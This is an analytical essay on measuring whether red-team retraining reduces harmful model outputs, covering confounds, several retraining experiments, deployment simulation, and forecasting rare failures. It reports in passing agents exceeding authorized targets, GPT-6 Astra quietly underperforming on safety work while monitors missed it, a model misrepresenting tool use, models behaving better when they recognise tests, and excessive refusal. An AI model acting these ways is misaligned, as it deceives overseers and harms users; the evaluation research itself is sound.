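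When harmful replies are very rare, false alarms can hide almost all of a change in their rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that the false alarm rate dominates the error in such cases. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1.09% of all replies, nearly eleven times the true rate. If the next version produces no harmful replies, the judge will still flag 1.00%. People then have to check the flagged replies themselves, using the same procedure for both versions.

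## Whether retraining on the findings caused the change

Suppose a new release really does produce fewer harmful outputs than the old one, on a fair test with a reliable judge. The developer attacked the old model and trained the new one on what it found, but it also changed many other things in between. To credit the red-teaming, one has to know how the new release would have done if the developer had made all the other changes and left the findings out of the training data. The fall in the attack success rate (ASR) then splits into two parts:

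ASR(old) − ASR(new) = [ASR(old) − ASR(new, without findings)] + [ASR(new, without findings) − ASR(new)]

A system card gives the change in attack success rate (ASR) between two versions, but the effect of retraining on the findings can't be calculated from the two published scores. If the ASR fell from 12% to 7% but would have fallen to 8% without that retraining, the retraining accounts for one point of the five-point fall. If the ASR would have risen to 15%, perhaps because the new model answers more questions, the retraining accounts for eight points, more than the whole published fall. Retraining may also have helped a release that does worse than its predecessor.

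### What else changes between two releases

- The new release may have a different base model, which can be better at seeing through a disguised request but may also know more that is dangerous.
- Developers add training data for other purposes, such as coding or friendlier conversation, and this can change how often a model refuses.
- Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to check a request against the rules. Users and testers can often adjust how much they do.
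- The developer may have rewritten its policy on what to refuse.
- Safeguards around the model come and go.
- The test may use different settings, prompts or judges.
- The attackers may differ, as they did between Franco's tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The published gains for Llama 2 and Phi-3 don't rule out several of these explanations, and neither do most system cards. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that 8.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to difficult prompts about sexual content broke its policy, up from 3.0% for the previous model. OpenAI also added a safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, so ChatGPT's users might see less of this material even though the model itself got worse. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. The scores therefore don't show how the model behaves when it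 reasons for longer.

A model can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's table lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which failed on 39.6%, 20.3% and 17.3% of difficult prompts about gore. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 23.5%, fewer than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but more than the June version, which OpenAI used for its comparison.

The update repeats OpenAI's warning that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. On the same test in August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 for hate, slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant's perfect 1.000. But GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.827 in May, and comparing that score with Sol's August score would make failures appear to fall almost tenfold, from 17.3% to 1.8%. That apparent fall comes from combining two tables, so retraining can't explain it.

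Sometimes a drop in harmful behavior is clearly real, but its cause is unclear. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra belongs to a new generation, and OpenAI designed the test around a failure of earlier models.

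Companies also tend to respond to a failure with several measures at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in unexpected ways during internal use. The company paused access, then built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Combining measures is sensible for preventing another failure, but it makes it very hard to tell which one worked.

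### Three experiments over several rounds

Researchers can isolate the effect of retraining more easily on open models, because they can copy a model and retrain only the copy. Both versions then have the same base model and earlier training.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, studied attacks that span a conversation. They trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr and Llama 2, against another model that played the attacker. In each of three rounds, they sampled 1,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful goals for the attacker to pursue in up to five turns. They then trained the attacker on its better attempts and the chat model on pairs of better and worse replies. They scored each reply by how the conversation ended.

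In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained an attacker and a target together for three rounds. The target was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions but with no additional safety training. Each round produced 125,000 labelled replies to automatically written attacks. They took about 2,000 pairs from these replies, each with a safe and an unsafe reply to the same attack, and mixed them with 7,000 or 14,000 pairs of general data.

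The largest of the three projects comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Safin-1.5*, describe a 35-billion-parameter model that went through a retraining loop called ReSI. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, tested the loop on four other models, including Safin-1.5's predecessor, Safin-1. In each round, a program attacks the current model with automated tools and keeps the attacks that work. It tries out short training runs that combine different sources of attacks with different training methods, then runs up to two of the best recipes at full scale and adjusts them. A candidate can replace the current model only if it meets three conditions:

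ASR(candidate) < ASR(current model)

benign compliance(candidate) ≥ benign compliance(starting model) − ε

instruction following(candidate) ≥ instruction following(starting model) − ε

Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that a model answers in full, and the tolerance ε is 3 percentage points in ReSI's default settings. The last two conditions use the starting model as the baseline, rather than the current one, so that small losses can't add up from round to round. The program selects the qualifying candidate with the largest fall in ASR. If none qualifies, it keeps the current model and stops. This happened after one to three accepted rounds on the four models.

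### Attacks that training did not include

After MTSA's three rounds, the final attacker's success rate was 23.5% against Zephyr, down from 74.5% against the original model, and 24.0% against Llama 2, down from 50.5%. Both models had trained against earlier versions of this attacker, so the more interesting result is for two attack methods that other researchers had developed and that weren't used in training. Their success rates against Zephyr fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. However, the model may have already seen some of the test requests in training. AdvBench, a public collection, supplied 317 of the training requests and all 200 test requests, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether the two sets overlap.

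Diao and colleagues ran every version of their attacker against every version of the target.

| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1% as the target was retrained, but the newest attacker, whose output the final target had never trained on, succeeded against it 74.0% of the time. When each target faces the attacker from its own round, the rates are 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%, so the attacker improved at least as fast as the defence. Retraining still had some effect on new attacks, since the newest attacker's success rate was 21 percentage points lower against the final target than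 against the original one.

The fixed test revealed little, as a comparison with Meta's own safety-trained version of the same Llama 3 model shows. Meta's version failed on 5.5% of Diao and colleagues' test prompts, close to the final target's 7.0%. But the newest attacker succeeded against Meta's version only 17.7% of the time, less than a quarter of its success rate against the final target. The gap is partly because the attacker had practised on the final target's line of models and not on Meta's.

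For Safin-1.5, the best test of unseen attacks is X-Teaming, in which several models plan an attack and adapt it over a conversation. Its success rate was 64.8% on Safin-1 and 32.1% on Safin-1.5. H-CoT, which interferes with a model's written reasoning, succeeded 82% of the time on Safin-1 and 14% on Safin-1.5. The Safin team describes both attacks as outside the training pool, but it used H-CoT prompts to choose among recipes and checkpoints, so the H-CoT result is not an independent test.

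In the ReSI experiments, the same 50 H-CoT prompts could be used both to choose a checkpoint and to compute the final score. For the Qwen model, the program selected a checkpoint with an H-CoT rate of 4% over a later one with a rate of 8%, a difference of two replies. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and add that single training runs can't establish statistical significance. GPT-4o also selected the attacks to train on and scored the final safety tests, so a model could have improved partly by learning to give replies that GPT-4o rates as safe. That probably doesn't fully explain the drop in X-Teaming's average success rate over the four models, from 86.0% to 31.5%.

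### Training without the findings

Neither MTSA nor the Shanghai projects trained a control model without the red-teaming findings. Guo and colleagues compared their method with two other red-teaming loops. After Zephyr was trained with those loops, the MTSA attacker still succeeded against it 48.5% and 52.5% of the time. This comparison shows how well each method uses attacks, but not what the attacks themselves contributed. It also favours MTSA, because only MTSA's models had been trained against earlier versions of that attacker.

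Diao and colleagues did train a control, on all of their general data and none of the attacks. It failed on 65.1% of the test prompts, slightly more than the original target's 62.2%, while the target that had been through the loop failed on 7.0%, so the general data can't explain the improvement. But the control received no safety examples. A few thousand plain harmful requests paired with good refusals might have produced much of the same drop in a model with so little safety training. Commercial models get such examples anyway, so for them the question is how much the red team's findings add to that training.

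In ReSI, the winning recipe for Safin-1 lists prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, along with harmless requests and general data, but none of the attacks that the automated tools had generated. X-Teaming's success rate still fell from 64.8% to 43.4%. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, so the training did include attacks, but searching for new ones may have contributed less than the method's name suggests.

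Safin-1.5 also differs from Safin-1 in its architecture. Its developers moved hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge into separate parts of the network, which they remove before release. They also gave the model more general training. The middle column below shows the model after these changes but before the retraining loop.

| | Safin-1 | Before the loop | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
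| H-CoT success rate | 82.0% | 64.0% | 14.0% |
| X-Teaming success rate | 64.8% | not given | 32.1% |
| WildJailbreak success rate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 88.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 77.1% | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.6% | 92.6% | 87.1% |

Of the 68-point fall on H-CoT, 18 points came before the loop started. The same split is impossible for X-Teaming without the missing figure. The loop alone took Safin-1 down by 21 points, about two thirds of the 33-point difference between Safin-1 and Safin-1.5, but the two runs used different recipes.

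The training method can matter as much as the findings. Diao and colleagues trained one copy of their target on the first round's attacks with direct preference optimization and another on the same data with supervised fine-tuning. The copy trained with preference optimization failed on 21.4% of the test prompts. The fine-tuned copy failed on 67.9%, no better than before training. Training once on the data from all three rounds gave a failure rate of 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for three successive updates. In one ReSI trial, the H-CoT rate rose from 16% to 26% when the number of training examples increased from 1,022 to 4,092, although the mix of data and the length of training also changed. A developer who adopts a better training method between releases could therefore see a large improvement even if the red-teaming findings are no better than the previous year's.

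### What happened to general ability

MTSA had little effect on usefulness. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 6.76 to 6.78, and Llama 2's from 5.64 to 5.57. The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. A table by Guo and colleagues shows Zephyr's XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better), but their text reports a 5.62% increase in unnecessary refusals.

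The safety training in SEAS probably did not cause the target model's gain in general ability. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 4.6 to 13.3, but the control trained only on general data reached 13.4.

Safin-1.5 lost almost nothing compared with Safin-1, but compared with the model just before the loop it lost 8.4 points on harmless requests, 5.5 on following instructions and 2.4 on knowledge. The architecture change and the accompanying training had raised all three scores, and the retraining then lowered each by most of what it had gained, or more. The Safin team also tested four leading commercial and open models, which fully answered 98.8% to 100% of the harmless requests, against 86.8% for Safin-1.5. Some of Safin-1.5's resistance to attack may therefore come from refusing too much.

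A loss of 8.4 points exceeds ReSI's default tolerance of 3, if the acceptance test measured losses from the model just before the loop. By default, that test checks only 50 harmless requests, so each reply is worth 2 points and a real loss of 8 can go unnoticed, especially when the program tries many candidates. The test also protects only the abilities it measures. The Ministral model passed but lost 5 points on a set of difficult science questions. Retraining doesn't always cause such losses. ReSI raised the share of harmless requests answered in full by 2.8 points for Qwen and 2 points for DeepSeek.

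### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic did the work of alignment researchers, developing training methods that reduced ten measured failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

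This is good evidence that further training can reduce a known failure once somebody has defined it and can score it, but weaker evidence about large releases. Zheng and colleagues point out that the agents worked on one well-characterized failure at a time, whereas a developer has to reduce many at once, including some nobody has described, while attackers change their methods. Results may also vary with the model. When Zheng and colleagues tried A3, another automated method from Anthropic's alignment blog, on their four models, it lowered X-Teaming's success rate by 42 percentage points on DeepSeek but by only 4 on Ministral.

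### Two branches from one checkpoint

A developer could directly measure the effect of retraining on the findings by training three copies of a checkpoint from before the final safety training. The first copy would train on the red team's findings. The second would train for the same number of steps on the same general data, but with ordinary safety examples in place of the findings. The third would train without safety examples, to show how much the ordinary ones achieve. The other changes between versions would then be the same for all three copies.

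Each branch needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data can produce models that differ in safety. Suppose the true ASR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and testers make 500 independent attacks on each model, about 10% of which succeed. With *k* runs per branch, the standard error of the difference between two branches is

√(2 × (3² + 1.3²) ÷ *k*) points

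This is 4.6 points with one run per branch and 2.1 with five. Ten times as many attacks on a single pair of models would reduce it only to 4.3, so the money is better spent on more runs.

The red team should start after training ends, look for new attacks, and receive models at random without knowing which branch each comes from. A different judge from the one used in training should score the replies. The developer should also measure over-refusal and general ability on prompts it did not use to choose a checkpoint.

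AI attackers need to be tested too, because one that holds back would make its target look safer. OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, and *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Regularly running the attacker on a model with known weaknesses would help reveal whether it is holding back.

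Redwood's study comes closest to this design, with a fixed amount of training data and randomly assigned testers, but it covered only a small classifier.

For a large model, the branches share the expensive early training, and the developer does not have to release those trained without the findings. Ten extra runs of the final stage may still cost too much. A cheaper version needs only one model. The developer sorts the findings into families of similar attacks, picks half of the families at random for training, and has testers write new attacks in every family. If the new attacks fail more often in the families used for training, training on the findings caused the difference. This method understates the benefit when training on some families also protects the model against the others.

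## Whether test results predict harmful outputs in ordinary use

Even if retraining clearly lowers the success rate of hostile probes, the people who use the model may not see fewer harmful outputs. What they see depends on how often each kind of request comes up:

rate in use = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *w* is the share of requests that are of one kind, and *p* is the chance that the model answers a request of that kind harmfully. The attack success rate (ASR) on a probe set is the same sum with different weights, which the red-teamers set when they choose their probes. In this invented example, a new version resists jailbreaks much better but handles sensitive questions slightly worse.

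| Kind of request | Share of probes | Share of use | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0% | 98.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sensitive questions asked in good faith | 20% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 10% |

The failure rate on the probe set falls from 32.2% to 8.4%, but harmful replies in 100,000 ordinary requests rise from about 24 to 31, because the ten jailbreaks produce three fewer and the 1,000 sensitive questions produce ten more. This count treats all harmful replies as equal, although one successful jailbreak could do more damage than ten bad answers to sensitive questions.

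OpenAI's own figures show a similar divergence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports how often models failed on the company's difficult prompts (the Production Benchmarks) and how often an automatic judge found the same nine kinds of harm in real ChatGPT conversations. The table averages the failure rates on the difficult prompts and adds up the rates from real conversations, so a reply that falls into two categories counts twice in the total.

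| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on difficult prompts | 7.7% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 in use | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, failures on the difficult prompts fell by 44%, while harmful replies in ordinary use rose by 18%. The rise doesn't prove the model got worse, because people may have asked for different things and OpenAI changed the product's standing instructions during that period. The rate for a given harm also often varied more from week to week within a single release than between releases.

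### What 99.9534% means

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* added estimates from what the company calls representative prompts. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply in recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It then extrapolated from this sample to all of the new model's replies, assuming that the new model's users would have much the same conversations as GPT-5.2's users.

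OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy. The other 0.0466% would be 466,000 replies in every billion. Four decimal places suggest more precision than a sample can give. A sample of 200,000 conversations, for example, would contain about 93 harassing replies, with a margin of error of about 20% from chance alone.

The figure describes the model without its safeguards, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations. It also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, the severity of each violation or how the violations are spread among users. A few people who keep asking for abusive text could be responsible for most of the violations.

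After the release, OpenAI's judge classified 63.4 replies per 100,000 as harassing, about a third more than the card's estimate, though OpenAI had changed its measurement methods. OpenAI had concluded in the card that very significant increases in harmful behaviour were unlikely. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured rate of hateful replies rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000, and the rate of extremist replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6. Both kinds of reply are still rare, but a check for regressions should detect a doubling.

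### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) tests the method more fully. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They cut off each conversation from one release at a randomly chosen user message and had the next model reply. A program searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and automatic judges counted cases of 20 known kinds, including disallowed content and lies about using tools. After each release, the same judges labelled real conversations with the new model.

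The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and revised them after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The gap is less impressive than it looks, partly because three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not show a change in either direction. The simulation got all three right, but judging by the published rates, each of those predictions probably rested on only one to three harmful replies per model. Overall, the simulation alone was right in five cases and the difficult prompts alone in none (McNemar's test, *p*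 = 0.06).

Before a release, a developer also can't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation predicts. When the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 10 of 12 cases. Across all 27 comparisons, large and small, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts did so 16 times.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers estimate that without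 these differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.66). Its predictions were closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes but in only 3 of the other 9, so it is more useful as a warning of large changes than as a measure of small improvements. It can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. The researchers found that their search program would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

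Replaying the work of agents is harder, because a model that edits files or sends requests could do real damage during the test, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the best evidence of improvement on realistic tasks, although OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

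### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other change was statistically significant. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple tests, so one false positive among the ten categories would not be surprising.

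The GPT-5.6 card gives these forecasts but does not report how they turned out. Its median error, a factor of 1.2, comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own past conversations. This measures how well OpenAI can reproduce a released model, which is easier than forecasting the behaviour of a new one. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

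### When a model recognizes a test

Probe results can also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests of a certain kind, and retraining cuts this to 2% when the model detects a test but leaves it at 20% otherwise. If the retrained model classifies 90% of probes and 5% of real requests as tests, it answers 3.8% of the probes but 19.1% of the same requests in ordinary use.

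Retraining on red-team findings could improve a model's test results without making it less harmful in ordinary use. Red-team prompts often have features that real requests lack, such as contrived stories or stock phrases, and a model can increase its reward by learning to refuse prompts that contain them.

OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test for behaviour such as deception or cheating. Finally, they measured metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task.

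| | Real use | Replays | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The replays looked much like real use on all three measures, which is a strong point in their favour. But the comparison didn't include any tests made up of jailbreaks or plain harmful requests, and the model seems to have recognised the tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. We therefore can't assume that it would detect red-team probes with the same near-perfect accuracy.

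*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison for harmful requests. The open model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 14.0% of its responses to HarmBench requests, 29.5% of its responses to one set of jailbreaks, and 9.5% of its responses to WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The rates were higher for harmful probes than for real conversations, but the difference was much smaller than in OpenAI's comparison.

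*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports experiments suggesting that recognizing a test can make a model either more or less likely to carry out harmful tasks. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out in realistic scenarios rose from 20.1% to 41.8%. In another model, QwQ, suppressing this activity lowered the share from 36.2% to 28.8%, and strengthening it raised the share to 56.3%. A model that thinks a scenario is only a test may behave more cautiously, or it may decide that nothing it does will cause real harm.

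*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, and its results moved back towards those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Part of the newer model's better score may therefore have depended on recognizing the tests. The speaker leaves open whether it did, and suppressing features can also disrupt a model in other ways.

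Other evidence points to smaller effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models refuse more often when they mention a test, but the mention may not cause the refusal, since a blatantly dangerous request could prompt both. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers little or not at all. A model may already have settled on its answer by the time it mentions the test.

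How often a model mentions being tested is also a poor guide to how often it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues report that AISI asked two successive Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer version recognized fewer tests.

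Researchers can't yet reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity, even though this model relied on conspicuous clues to recognize tests.

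A model's recognition that it is being tested can also change during training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* follows an open model through its final stage of reinforcement learning. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the model's remarks about being tested became about 1.5 times as common. On prompts that drew such a remark only some of the time, the model refused more often when it made one. This difference seemed to grow over the stage, but it varied a lot between checkpoints. The experiment did not isolate training on red-team findings, so it is still unknown whether that training has the same effect.

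In a September update to Astra's system card, OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider its alignment results alongside its findings on whether the model recognizes tests. A developer can check whether test recognition affects the results by putting the same harmful requests into realistic conversations and into obvious tests, then giving both sets to the old and new versions. If the new version improves only on the obvious tests, the improvement probably won't carry over to ordinary use.

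### Forecasting rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic sample will miss most very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to working. They define a prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that fails ten times in a row may still have a *p* of 1%. They convert each probability into a score:

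ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extending the line to a larger *n* forecasts the score of the most effective prompt in a larger set.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 elicits a harmful output at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 0.1% of the time. If *p* is that rate, −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the developer can estimate, before anyone writes more prompts, that the most effective of 10,000 would work about 0.6% of the time and the most effective of 100,000 about 2%.

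Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

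The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of these larger errors must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

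Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which can be calculated directly from the model. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the best prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. It can estimate how risk grows with the number of attempts, but not how much a better jailbreak would increase it. To compare versions, a developer would have to measure the probabilities again for each one. Because the forecasts are often several times too high or too low, they can't show that a new release has halved the rate of rare failures.

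Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of replies needed to estimate how often a prompt elicits a harmful reply when such replies are rare. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this less safe copy, and correct for the change. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method applies only to known prompts, so somebody still has to supply them.

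### What a sample of ordinary use leaves out

A random sample of conversations includes few determined attackers, but they may matter most for severe harms. OpenAI therefore treats its simulation as an addition to red-teaming. A low rate of harmful outputs in the sample is weak evidence of how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak.

Privacy rules and technical limits also exclude some conversations. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. Its main forecasts left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through its programming interface. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat, and many automated attacks would go through the programming interface. The rates measured after release exclude the same conversations, so even a forecast that matches them perfectly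 could be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole.

Future users may also differ from past ones. A new model may attract different people or make new tasks possible, and news events change what people ask about. In a replay, the new model writes only one reply, in a conversation whose earlier replies came from the old model. If the new model would have refused earlier or encouraged the user to go further, the replay won't show where the conversation would have led. In early experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they have not tested a release that greatly changed how people use the product.

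Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because only the developer has the conversations, so OpenAI's researchers tried replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. Predictions from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.
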